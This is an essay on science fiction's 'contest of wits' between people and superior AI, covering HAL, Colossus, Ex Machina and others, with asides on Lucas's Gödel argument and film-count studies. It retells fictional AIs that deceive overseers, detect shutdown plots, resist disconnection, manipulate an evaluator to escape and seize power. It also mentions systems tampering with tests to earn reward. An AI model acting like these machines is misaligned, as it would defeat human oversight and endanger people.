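# Outwitting the machine: science fiction's superior AI adversary and what people expect of AI safety

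## What is the contest-of-wits story about AI, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things that require intelligence in people, such as answering questions, planning or playing chess. The term also refers to the machines themselves. Writers imagined such machines long before engineers could build one, and many of their stories are about conflict. The contest-of-wits story is a recurring plot in novels, films and television in which a machine thinks faster and further ahead than any human, its aims conflict with those of the people around it, and they survive only if they can outthink or deceive it.

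A contest-of-wits story needs an AI that is better at thinking than its opponents, and an ending decided by a piece of thinking, such as a bluff, a riddle or a concealed plan, rather than by strength. The people need not win. In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015), the machine wins by deceiving both its maker and the man who tries to free it.

### Neighbouring kinds of story

Several other kinds of AI story resemble the contest of wits but differ from it. In a rebellion story, one side defeats the other by force. In the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, humanity destroyed its thinking machines in a war and made it a capital crime to build another, and guile played little part. Other writers make the artificial being tragic or friendly. Mary Shelley gave her creature in *Frankenstein* (1818) a grievance that readers can share, and the computer GERTY in the film *Moon* (2009)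 helps the hero to its own detriment.

A machine can also do harm by obeying too literally. The robots in Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1948) have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", so they forbid people to do anything risky and lobotomise those who object. The old joke about three wishes works in much the same way. The problem in these stories is the instruction, so outwitting the machine doesn't help unless someone can also rewrite its orders.

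Many works mix these kinds. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), conceals its intentions from the crew and kills most of them, which makes the film a contest of wits. But Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with the director Stanley Kubrick, later explained that HAL broke down because its orders required it both to report truthfully and to keep a secret. A rough test is to ask what would have saved the characters. The contest of wits is the main plot only if the answer is a cleverer move, rather than more weapons or better instructions.

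### Outwitting devils and spirits

People told contest-of-wits stories before there were machines to put in them. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman frees a jinni, a kind of spirit, from a copper jar, and the jinni offers him only a choice of how to die. The fisherman asks how such a large being fitted into such a small jar. The jinni climbs back in to show him, and the fisherman shuts the lid. In a tale that the brothers Grimm collected, a peasant and a devil agree to share two harvests. The devil will get whatever grows above the ground in the first year and whatever grows below it in the second. The peasant plants turnips the first year and wheat the second, so the devil gets nothing of value from either harvest.

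Such tales are hard to date because people told many of them long before anyone wrote them down. Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016), in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, used a method from evolutionary biology to date folktales. They recorded which of 275 tales of magic occur among 50 populations that speak Indo-European languages, selected the tales whose spread follows the languages' family tree and not just geographic distance, and estimated how likely each was to have existed at each fork of the tree. One of these was "The Smith and the Devil", in which a blacksmith trades his soul for the power to weld any materials together and then sticks the devil to something immovable, such as a tree. They estimated an 87% probability that speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the common ancestor of these languages, already told it, probably in the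 Bronze Age.

That figure deserves some caution. Three other tales that had looked equally old failed the same test, and in an earlier step of the analysis no tale reached 70% at the root of the tree. *How oral traditions develop*, a 2025 study of a folktale from the Andes, calls the Bronze Age dating an "astonishing claim". The smith's story is certainly old, but its age is still uncertain.

The Greeks even had a version with an artificial being. Talos, a bronze giant, guards the island of Crete, and in one ancient account the sorceress Medea promises to make him immortal, then pulls out the nail that keeps the fluid of life inside him. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of English-language research on AI in science fiction, traces the protective robot of *Terminator 2* to Talos and *The Matrix* to Pandora's box. These likenesses do not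 establish that any screenwriter worked from the myths. Pintér's more modest point, that some of the conflicts in AI films are far older than science fiction, is easier to accept.

In the folk tales, a weak person defeats a strong opponent by exploiting the opponent's vanity or the exact wording of a contract. But the devil and the jinni are powerful rather than clever. Later authors who pit people against a more intelligent machine have to explain much better why the trick works, because the machine should have foreseen it.

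### From Butler to Asimov

The story of the machine that outgrows its makers owes a great deal to Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became known as a novelist. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he sent a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* treats machinery as a new kingdom of life. It describes people selecting and improving machines much as nature selects animals, but faster, so that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler expects that, without any battle, the machines will come to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and kindly on the whole, because they will need someone to feed and mend them. He still calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is already impossible, human servitude has already begun.

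Butler reworked the argument for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machines. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them. Its author reasons that consciousness once arose on a planet that had looked like a lifeless cinder, so nobody can rule out that it will arise again in metal. He does not fear any existing machine, but he is alarmed that machines change at a speed human minds have no prospect of matching. He therefore wants the most advanced ones destroyed, although he admits they are harmless. To those who would rely on human moral influence, he replies that it will never be safe "to repose much trust in the moral sense of any machine". Some reviewers thought Butler was mocking Darwin, which he denied. Butler supplied the superior machine and the argument for acting early, but his machines do not scheme against anyone.

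The contest of wits came into these stories through chess. From 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen, and later other owners, exhibited the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a strong human player hidden in its cabinet. Edgar Allan Poe argued in an 1836 essay that it must be a fraud because it sometimes lost, whereas a true machine would always win. Several of his other guesses about the Turk were wrong, but the later plot depends on the same assumption, that a thinking machine would not make mistakes. In Ambrose Bierce's short story "Moxon's Master", which appeared in the *San Francisco Examiner* on 16 April 1899, an inventor checkmates the chess machine he has built, and it kills him. The story is a borderline example of the type because the human wins the game, but it does set a person against a thinking machine.

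Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are manufactured workers who rebel against the people they serve and almost exterminate them. They win by numbers and force, so the play is the model for stories of machine rebellion rather than for stories in which humans and machines try to outwit each other. The two kinds of story have been linked ever since, and audiences often remember them as one.

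Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and writer, disliked the plot in which the creature turns on its maker, and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". From 1942 his robots obeyed Three Laws, which required them to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. In the stories the laws conflict, and the characters have to reason out why a robot misbehaves, which made the contest an intellectual puzzle with stated rules. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947) a robot hides among identical ones, and the psychologist Susan Calvin has to devise a test that will expose it. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) powerful computers called the Machines manage the world economy. They have quietly moved their opponents out of positions of influence, and nobody tries to outwit them. Kanta Dihal, a researcher on AI narratives who appears in the University of Cambridge's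 *From Homer to HAL*, points out that Asimov devised the laws to generate plots, and that flawless laws would have left him with no stories to tell.

### From the Cold War to the Entity

In the 1960s, the adversary became a computer without a body that controlled weapons. Governments were handing early warning and air defence to large computers, and novelists imagined the worst that could follow. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and rules by nuclear threat. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a war computer has wiped out humanity except for a handful of people, whom it keeps alive to torment. People can't physically fight machines like these, which are present throughout their networks and can listen in. They can resist only through secrecy and trickery, so the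 contest of wits becomes almost the only plot available. *2001* added a courteous, reasonable voice, and with it the possibility that a machine might lie to people who had every reason to trust it.

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) reused the defence computer, now called Skynet, and gave it soldiers. Much of the action is pursuit and gunfire, but the film adds an unusual kind of foresight, since Skynet sends a killer back in time to prevent its chief opponent from being born. In the Wachowskis' *The Matrix* (1999), the machines control everything their captives see and hear, so a person must discover the deception before any contest can begin.

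The two most recent *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), update the type with the Entity, an AI with no fixed location that falsifies digital information and predicts what its opponents will do. The heroes fall back on old equipment it cannot reach, while governments race to own it rather than destroy it. Shooting on the first film began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's public release, so the Entity came from older stories rather than the recent AI boom, although audiences first saw it during the boom.

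### How present AI systems work

The machine in these stories usually arrives complete, with a purpose that somebody built in or that it chose for itself. Engineers make today's best-known AI systems differently. These are *language models*, which learn to predict text. Developers show the model a passage, and it computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. A program compares this prediction with what actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, possibly many billions of them, to make the right continuation slightly more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

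The first and largest stage of this process is *pretraining*, in which the model learns from a vast body of human writing, including web pages, books, computer code, science fiction and arguments about whether AI will destroy us. Developers then train the model further, using people's judgements of its answers and tasks that a program can check, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant. Nobody writes out its conduct as a list of laws like Asimov's. Developers may write down principles, but the model has to acquire them through training, and developers find out how well that has worked largely by trying out the trained model.

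An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. It is usually built around a language model. Surrounding software runs the model's output as a command, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. An agent's mistake may therefore delete a file or send a payment to the wrong person, while a chatbot's mistake only produces a bad sentence.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and *misalignment* is a failure to do so. Misalignment does not require malice or rebellion. If developers reward a system whenever a program passes its tests, the system may learn to tamper with the tests. Williamson's over-protective robots therefore illustrate the problem as well as Skynet does, and perhaps better.

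*Oversight* means the tests, monitoring, limits and human decisions that people use to check and correct an AI system. It includes reading records of what an agent did, requiring a person's permission before a risky action, and being able to switch the system off. An *evaluation* is a structured test used in oversight. Some evaluations measure ability by scoring the system on a set of tasks. In others, researchers examine conduct by inventing a situation in which, say, lying would benefit the system, and recording what it does. Calvin's search for the hidden robot is a fictional evaluation, made difficult because the robot knows she is looking for it.

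### Three separate claims

Critics of the contest-of-wits plot often say it has given people the wrong idea about AI. This complaint combines three claims, each of which needs separate evidence.

One claim is that the contest of wits is the typical AI plot, so people who read novels and watch films will mostly encounter AI as a superior enemy. Testing this requires counting stories, and the result will depend on whether the count includes all works or only famous ones. The Cambridge researchers found that many AI narratives are about control, but a story about control may involve a rebellion, or an AI that follows orders literally, without any contest of wits.

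Another claim is that the stories change the minds of the public, researchers or officials. Dihal and her Cambridge colleagues hold that stories about a new technology can significantly influence how people develop, regard and regulate it. Pintér reviewed the studies and concludes that the effect on laypeople is not linear and depends heavily on context. People who already fear machines may also choose to watch films about dangerous ones, so a link between viewing and fear is weak evidence of which came first.

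The last is that the stories are wrong about AI, which presupposes that they are forecasts. The scholar Isabella Hermann, whose work Pintér reviews, regards fictional AI as drama and metaphor and thinks it is a mistake to read it as prediction. Sarah Dillon, one of the leaders of the Cambridge project, calls the same fiction a store of "thought experiments" about what might happen, so it is fair to ask how well the experiments match real systems.

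None of these claims implies the others. A single very successful film could change many minds even if few other films resemble it, and a very common plot might not affect what its audience believes. A story might also frighten people about something that is in fact dangerous.

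## How do the humans in these stories beat the machine, or fail to?

To outwit an opponent, a person has to work out what it knows, what it wants and what it will probably do next. Chess players routinely do this with computers. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Dennett (1996) calls the chess computer Deep Blue an "intentional system", meaning that an observer can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. The predictions work even though these may be only skeletal versions of human beliefs and desires.

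The characters in a contest-of-wits story treat the machine in this way, and it does the same to them, usually better. An author who wants the humans to win therefore has to give the machine a weakness, something it cannot foresee or cannot help doing. Writers have found several, each based on a different guess about what a thinking machine would be like.

### Arguing a machine into self-destruction

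In the American television series *Star Trek* (1966–69), James Kirk, captain of the starship *Enterprise*, repeatedly defeats computers by talking to them. Computational Complexity (2015), a blog on theoretical computer science, complains, "Too many episodes end with Kirk convincing a computer or robot to destroy itself".

In "The Changeling", first broadcast on 29 September 1967, the opponent is Nomad, a space probe about a metre long that has killed four billion people. Jackson Roykirk, an engineer on Earth, built it to search for new life. After a meteor damaged its memory, it merged with an alien probe built to sterilise soil samples, and it now destroys whatever it finds imperfect. It spares the *Enterprise* only because it mistakes Kirk for Roykirk, a mistake that Kirk and his first officer, Spock, encourage. Then Kirk loses his temper and tells Nomad that he is a "biological unit",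 which it considers inferior. Nomad decides to return to Earth and sterilise it, and shuts off the ship's life support.

Kirk has spoiled his own deception, so he has to rely on argument. He gets Nomad to agree that it must sterilise everything that is in error, without exception. Then he tells it that he is not its creator, Roykirk, who is dead. Nomad has therefore made three errors. It mistook Kirk for Roykirk, failed to notice the mistake, and did not sterilise itself for either error. Nomad can only repeat the word "error", and the crew beam it into space just before it destroys itself.

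Kirk's argument is an ordinary deduction, not strictly a paradox, from a rule that Nomad has stated and a fact that it has overlooked. The deduction is fatal because Nomad will not bend the rule and acts immediately on any conclusion it reaches. In *The Changeling*, a review on the science fiction website Reactor, Torie Atkinson asks why Nomad doesn't just assume that Kirk, being imperfect, must be the one in error. Nomad believes that it is perfect, but now has evidence that it has made a mistake. To be consistent, it must reject either the belief or the evidence, and it could logically reject either one. A cleverer machine would have disbelieved Kirk or added an exception to its rule. In the original draft, according to Reactor, Kirk did not argue at all. He fed the probe all the literature in the ship's computer, and the illogic destroyed it.

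"I, Mudd" (November 1967) does use a real paradox. More than 200,000 androids have captured the crew and plan to take charge of humanity for its own good. Spock notices that Norman is the only android outside a named series and concludes that he coordinates the others. The crew confuse the androids with contradictions and absurd playacting. Then Kirk tells Norman that everything the conman Harry Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd tells Norman that he, Mudd, is lying. In the dialogue on the fan site TrekCore, Norman reasons that if everything Mudd says is a lie, he must be telling the truth, but if he is telling the truth, then he is lying, as he said. Norman burns out, and all the other androids stop.

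Norman could have rejected Kirk's claim that everything Mudd says is a lie, since even habitual liars sometimes tell the truth. Mudd's own sentence is harder to resolve. If "I am lying" refers to itself, it is false if it is true and true if it is false. Philosophers have discussed this liar paradox since antiquity, and they still disagree about whether the sentence is false, meaningless or something else. But a reasoner can notice that a question has no good answer and move on, and the plot works only if the machine lacks this ability.

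In "The Ultimate Computer", from March 1968, Kirk appeals to a machine's conscience instead. Richard Daystrom has built a computer, the M-5, to run a starship without a crew, and has imprinted the patterns of his own mind on its circuits. During a training exercise it attacks other ships with live weapons and kills hundreds of people. Daystrom tries to reason with it but fails, ending in self-pity about his career. Kirk asks the M-5 its purpose, and it says it exists to protect lives. When he points out that it has committed murder, it accepts that the penalty is death and shuts itself down. The *Enterprise* is left crippled, with other ships closing in to destroy it. Kirk then saves the ship by predicting what a person will do. He lets it drift with its shields down, counting on the opposing commander, who knows him, to hold fire.

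A fourth trick is to keep a computer busy. In another episode, the mind of Jack the Ripper takes over the ship's computer, and Spock tries to drive it out by ordering the computer to calculate the last digit of π. Since π has no last digit, the calculation can never finish. Computational Complexity gives this as an example of how often the series gets computing wrong. But an operating system can limit an endless task's share of the machine's time, or cancel the task.

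All of these tricks assume that a machine follows its rules rigidly, even to its own destruction. Kirk also needs to know the rules, and Nomad and the M-5 conveniently tell him their purposes when he asks. Humans live comfortably with contradictions, and the series treats this as a strength. The online essay *Star Trek (1966-69)* finds the same opposition in the frequent quarrels between Spock, who stands for machine logic, and the emotional Doctor McCoy, and considers the contrast unnecessarily sharp.

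### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Six years before Nomad, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (not the John Meredyth Lucas who wrote "The Changeling") argued that a human mind can always find something that a given machine cannot do. His paper, *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961), tries to refute mechanism, the view that the mind is a kind of machine. It does not mention fiction, and the resemblance between his argument and Kirk's is not evidence that either influenced the other.

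The argument depends on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system S that can do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about numbers that in effect means "G cannot be proved in S".

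Suppose S proved G. S includes enough arithmetic to check that proof, so it could also prove that G is provable. But that is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because G is the claim that S does not prove it.

Lucas then applies the theorem to machines. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so anyone with enough time and paper could write the operations down as rules of inference and the assumptions as axioms. The machine can then produce as true only the arithmetic that this formal system can prove. The system has its own statement G, which the machine can never produce as true, although a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concludes that the person's mind is not that machine.

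Lucas describes the dispute as a game. The mechanist moves first by specifying a machine that is supposed to match the mind, and Lucas replies with G, a statement the machine cannot produce. The mechanist may add G to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with a different G. The mechanist may even build in a procedure for adding such statements without end, but that procedure must itself follow a finite rule, so the enlarged machine still has an unprovable truth. The mathematician Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time, never all of them at once. Lucas accepts this but thinks it beside the point, because he is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better.

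The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* S is consistent, G is true. A sufficiently strong S can prove this conditional statement too, so the person has no advantage there. To assert G itself, the person needs to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if the mechanist is right and the person is an instance of S, the person cannot prove it either. Claiming that the person can know it anyway assumes that the person is more than the machine, which is what the argument was meant to establish. The logician Hartley Rogers raised a version of this objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including G, so Gödel's limit does not apply to it.

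Lucas had considered these replies. He grants that people contradict themselves, but he says their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", which they correct when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would affirm anything. He adds that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think. This is true but does not help him much because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out, people may have to assume that they are consistent and still be inconsistent. A contradiction that never surfaces would not make anyone believe absurdities.

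Other critics questioned whether the person could find G. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that constructing G for a system requires a thorough understanding of the system, and that the system a human mind follows might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas's opponent could then name a machine that Lucas had no way to fault. Lucas replied by appealing to what people could do in principle, with help from other mathematicians and from computers.

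C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), published in the same journal as the original paper. He doubts that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" can settle the matter, and he applies the same trick to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, and if he does not, there is a truth that everyone else can state and he cannot. By his own standard, Lucas would then have the same limitation as the machine.

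The argument therefore shows at most that the mind is not a machine that is both consistent and known to be so, which is much weaker than its conclusion. It would also be of little use to Kirk, because presenting Lucas's machine with G does not destroy it. The machine only fails to produce one statement of arithmetic, and Lucas concedes that the question it fails on is a "niggling, even trivial" one. He also accepts that machines can outperform people at many other things, and that a sufficiently complicated one might answer Gödel's question, in which case he would say that its builders had created a mind and would no longer call it a machine.

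One of his side arguments applies directly to Nomad, though. Lucas thinks a machine with a rule for refusing any line of reasoning that is about to end in a contradiction would be irrational, like a man who stonewalls as soon as he sees where an argument is leading. That criticism may be fair, but a machine that stonewalls would win a fight for survival.

### Secret plans that the machine detects

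In the films about machines that watch everything, the humans usually plan in secret, and the outcome depends on whether the machine finds out. The astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* fail to keep their plan secret. David Bowman and Frank Poole begin to distrust the ship's computer, HAL, after it predicts the failure of an antenna part in which they can find no fault. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is mistaken, but HAL blames human error. According to the study guide Shmoop's *2001*, the two men go into a small pod to talk, on the pretext of checking its transmitter. They switch off the sound, then order HAL to rotate the pod to test whether it can still hear them. When the pod doesn't move, they agree to put the part back and to disconnect HAL if its prediction turns out to be wrong.

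Their test was sensible, but it checked only whether HAL could hear them. HAL sees them through the pod's window and reads their lips. *HAL's Legacy*, the book for which Dennett drafted his essay, has a chapter on speechreading by computers, according to the table of contents in the magazine Neural.

HAL then uses a pod to kill Poole, turns off the life support of the crew members in suspended animation, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman has left without his helmet, which HAL tells him will make the emergency airlock difficult to use. Bowman blows the hatch off his pod, crosses the airless gap and gets inside, then goes to HAL's memory centre and disconnects it piece by piece while it pleads with him to stop. The humans lose the contest of wits, but Bowman survives because HAL underestimates what a desperate man will try, and because the ship has a room where one person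 can shut HAL down by hand.

The astronauts also failed to ask what HAL would want. They treated it as faulty equipment, although Bowman did wonder what it would think about being disconnected. The *2001* entry in Machine Vision UiB, a University of Bergen database about machine vision in the arts, describes HAL as killing to prevent a disconnection that might make the mission fail. On this reading, it protects itself so that it can finish its job. Clarke's explanation, that HAL broke down because its orders conflicted, already appears in an early screenplay, where Mission Control's verdict is an "incompatible conflict" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Forget Skynet*). Bowman and Poole could not have worked this out, because they did not know that HAL had orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from them.

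In the film the humans try to deceive Hal, but in Clarke's novel Hal deceives Bowman by appearing to surrender. According to LitCharts' *chapter 26* summary, Bowman openly threatens to disconnect Hal unless it lets him wake the hibernating crew. To his surprise, Hal gives way and hands over the controls. Bowman starts to revive a crewmate, and then hears the airlock doors opening.

Secrecy fails more thoroughly in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Joseph Sargent's film of the D. F. Jones novel. The United States puts its nuclear weapons under the control of Colossus, a computer that its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed inside the Rocky Mountains and made almost impossible to attack. Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, and asks to be linked to it. The President agrees because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The computers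 begin with simple multiplication, soon reach mathematics that no human can follow, and settle on a private language. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other side's territory. The governments restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet town. The President had expected the machines to remain rivals like their owners, but both had the task of preventing war, and they could do that better together.

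Forbin then tries to regain control. He meets Guardian's designer in secret, but Colossus finds out and has the man killed. Forbin next persuades Colossus that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress, and it leaves them unobserved in bed, where they can pass on plans. One of the programmers tries to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and Colossus has those responsible shot. Meanwhile the two governments begin secretly replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes. The work speeds up when Colossus orders them to aim the missiles at new targets, which gives the engineers an excuse to open them. Forbin's team celebrate, but Colossus then announces that it has known about the sabotage all along and detonates two missiles in their silos, killing thousands.

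The conspirators took Colossus's silence as proof that it had not noticed. The astronauts made the same mistake when HAL failed to rotate the pod. People who plot against an opponent that can hide what it knows can't tell whether their secret has held until they act. The Colossus film ends with the computer in power and Forbin refusing to accept its rule. In Jones's two sequels, humans get free of Colossus, but with the help of Martians, who disable it because they want half of the Earth's oxygen.

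### Teaching the machine that nobody can win

John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) has a happier ending because its computer can learn. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for unreleased video games, accidentally connects to the WOPR, a military computer that plans and simulates nuclear war. He researches its designer, Stephen Falken, and gets in by guessing the password, "Joshua", the name of Falken's dead son. He chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays it in earnest, and military officers mistake its simulated Soviet attack for a real one.

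Lightman and Falken persuade the commanding general to wait, and no bombs fall. But the WOPR is still playing, and starts searching for the codes to launch real missiles. The officers cannot switch it off, because the missile silos are set to launch if they lose contact with headquarters, on the assumption that it has been destroyed. Lightman gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game ends in a draw. The computer then runs through one nuclear strategy after another, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up the launch, remarking that "the only winning move is not to play".

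Noughts and crosses is a good choice of lesson because a computer can prove that neither side can force a win. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a program can label the finished ones as won, lost or drawn and work backwards to the empty board, which turns out to be a draw if each player always makes the best available move. The argument about nuclear war is much looser, because the computer tries a long list of strategies, which is evidence but not proof. The conclusion also depends on the computer counting mutual destruction as a failure. A computer programmed only to lose fewer people than its enemy could run the same simulations and choose the best first strike.

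So the method works only on a machine that can change its mind, whereas Kirk relies on the machine being rigid. The machine's aim must also be basically acceptable, and its mistake must be a misunderstanding of the situation. Falken wanted the WOPR to learn that some games are futile, and Lightman finishes teaching it this. The lesson would not work on Colossus, which already understands nuclear war and uses the threat of it to get its way.

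### The examiner as the subject of the test

In *Ex Machina* a machine beats its human opponents by being more persuasive than they expect. Caleb, a young programmer, wins a stay at the remote home of Nathan, who runs the technology company where Caleb works. Nathan has built a robot, Ava, and asks Caleb to judge whether she has a mind. This is a variation on the test Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and has to tell which is which. Here Caleb can see that Ava is a machine, and Nathan wants to know whether she can still convince him that she has a mind.

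During their conversations, Ava repeatedly cuts the power, which turns off the cameras, and uses the outages to warn Caleb against Nathan. She also lets him believe she is attracted to him. Caleb learns that Nathan means to replace her with a newer model and wipe her memory. Caleb plans to get Nathan drunk and change the security system so that the doors will open, rather than lock, at the next power cut.

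Nathan has watched the plotting through a battery-powered camera. He tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could get a person to help her escape, and that he chose Caleb because of his internet searches. Ava has passed, but Nathan has found out too late, because Caleb suspected he was listening and altered the locks the day before. Ava walks out, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and leaves Caleb locked in the building.

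Nathan's experiment was flawed because Ava could pass only by winning over someone with access to the locks, which was also what he needed to prevent. More cameras would not have fixed this. Once she had passed, his safety depended on noticing in time. Ava wanted Caleb's help to escape, and he wrongly assumed that she also wanted him to come with her.

The film assumes that the machine has a hidden plan and a strong wish to survive, and it hides the plan from the audience too. In NPR's *Cineplexity*, a radio discussion of films about killer AI, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel says that viewers realise only in the last moments that they have no idea what the robot has been thinking. Even then they may be wrong about her, because the ending does not settle whether she ever felt anything for Caleb, or whether she would have treated him better if he had been less useful.

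### Going where the machine cannot follow

If a machine can read every message and forge every image, people can stop using the systems it controls. The television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) opens with a robot attack that disables a modern fleet through its software. The Galactica, an old warship, survives partly because its commander has always refused to connect its computers to one another.

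In the two *Mission: Impossible* films about the Entity, the characters base a whole strategy on this idea. In *Dead Reckoning Part One*, intelligence staff use typewriters to copy secret files onto paper before the Entity can alter them. The agent Ethan Hunt and his team have good reason to distrust anything electronic, because the Entity has already sunk the Russian submarine that carried it. It showed the crew an enemy vessel that did not exist, and the torpedo they fired came back and hit them. In Venice it imitates the voice of Hunt's colleague Benji over the radio and sends Hunt the wrong way, and a friend of his dies before he can reach her.

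Paper and typewriters protect information from the Entity but do not stop it, so in *The Final Reckoning* Hunt's team needs a way to attack it. The submarine wreck still holds the Entity's original source code, and Hunt's friend Luther has written a program that can poison the Entity. The Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one by one, and it wants to wait out the coming war in the computers of an underground vault in South Africa. Hunt's team lets it in and traps it on a single storage drive, which a skilled pickpocket has to pull out at exactly the right moment.

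This solution depends on the Entity's wish to survive, since a machine that did not care about its own future would not need the vault. The Entity is supposed to be everywhere, which would make it impossible to kill, so the writers also have to supply one original copy of its code and one place where it will gather. The films show a limit to the retreat to old technology, because the Entity's human agents can follow Hunt into places without computers.

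### The assumptions behind the methods

Six assumptions about the machine recur in these plots, although no single story needs all of them:

- **One mind.** A single centre makes the decisions, so defeating it defeats everything it controls.
- **A fixed goal.** The machine wants the same thing throughout, and people can use this to predict it.
- **Rigid logic.** It follows its rules wherever they lead and cannot set a contradiction aside.
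- **A wish to survive.** It will act to avoid being switched off or destroyed.
- **A hidden plan.** It knows what it intends and conceals this from people.
- **A single weak point.** There is some place, component or piece of code through which a few people can stop it.

Some of these help both the humans and the machines. The wish to survive lures the Entity into the vault, but it also makes Ava need to escape. A fixed goal makes Nomad predictable enough for Kirk to trap, but it also makes Colossus impossible to persuade. The assumption of a single weak point helps only the humans, and most of their victories depend on it. Without it, Bowman would have no memory centre to dismantle and Hunt would have no drive to remove. Kirk could still silence Norman, but the other androids would carry on.

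These descriptions may or may not fit real AI systems. The writers were not obliged to be accurate, and they needed a machine that was frightening for most of the story and beatable, or nearly so, at the end.

| Work | What the humans try | Outcome | What the method assumes about the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Changeling" (1967) | Kirk shows Nomad that it breaks its own rule | Nomad destroys itself | Fixed goal, rigid logic |
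| "I, Mudd" (1967) | The crew confront Norman with nonsense and the liar paradox | Norman burns out and all the androids stop | One mind, rigid logic, single weak point |
| "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) | Kirk convinces the M-5 that it is guilty of murder | The M-5 shuts itself down | Fixed goal, rigid logic, a conscience |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The astronauts plan in private to disconnect HAL | HAL reads their lips and kills most of the crew; Bowman disconnects it by hand | Limited senses (wrongly); single weak point (rightly) |
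| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Forbin and the two governments secretly sabotage the computer and its missiles | Colossus detects the sabotage and keeps power | That it will reveal what it knows, and that rival machines will stay rivals (both wrongly) |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Lightman has the computer play games that nobody can win | It abandons the launch | One mind, an acceptable goal, the ability to learn |
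| *Ex Machina* (2015) | Nathan tests whether Ava can manipulate Caleb; Caleb tries to free her | Ava escapes, Nathan dies and Caleb is trapped | That Nathan can contain her and that Caleb knows what she wants (both wrongly) |
| *Mission: Impossible* (2023 and 2025) | Hunt's team avoid networked technology, then lure the Entity into a trap | The team capture the Entity | One mind, a wish to survive, single weak point |

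## How common is the hostile, superior AI in fiction?

The fame of HAL, Skynet and Colossus is a poor guide to how common hostile, superior AIs are in fiction. Several researchers and journalists have tried to measure this by counting gloomy futures, villainous characters or types of machine, so their counts measure slightly different things. None of them specifically counted plots in which humans and machines match wits.

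### Counting films

Andrew Maynard, who studies how societies deal with new technology, collected 169 films from 31 countries, dating from 1927 to 2026, in which AI is central to the plot. In *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (Future of Being Human, 2026), he reports that 32% show a dystopia, meaning a world substantially worse than the present, at least partly because of AI. In 22%, life goes on much as it does now, with AI added. Another 12% show gradual improvement. To his surprise, the dystopian share has fallen since 1927.

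Maynard built the list with Claude Code, an AI programming agent he calls a "not-always-reliable research assistant". He says the categories are subjective and the work is not yet of publication quality. He has put the data and method online, so anyone who disagrees with a classification can change it and see how the totals change.

A harder problem is that Maynard's categories describe the future a film imagines, not how its AI behaves. He puts films in which AI defeats or displaces humanity in a separate category, "supersession", so a film in which the machines win outright may not be among the 32%. A film like *WarGames* may not be either, since its characters avert the disaster and life goes on as before. Maynard did find some films that portray AI as a risk but imagine a future much like the present. His figures are good evidence against the common belief that nearly all AI films are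 dystopian, but they don't give the proportion of hostile machines.

For *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, the data newsletter Stat Significant trained a model to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries, pick out those with an AI character, and classify the character as a friend or foe of humanity. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade. It is a villain about half the time, a proportion that has barely changed in seventy years.

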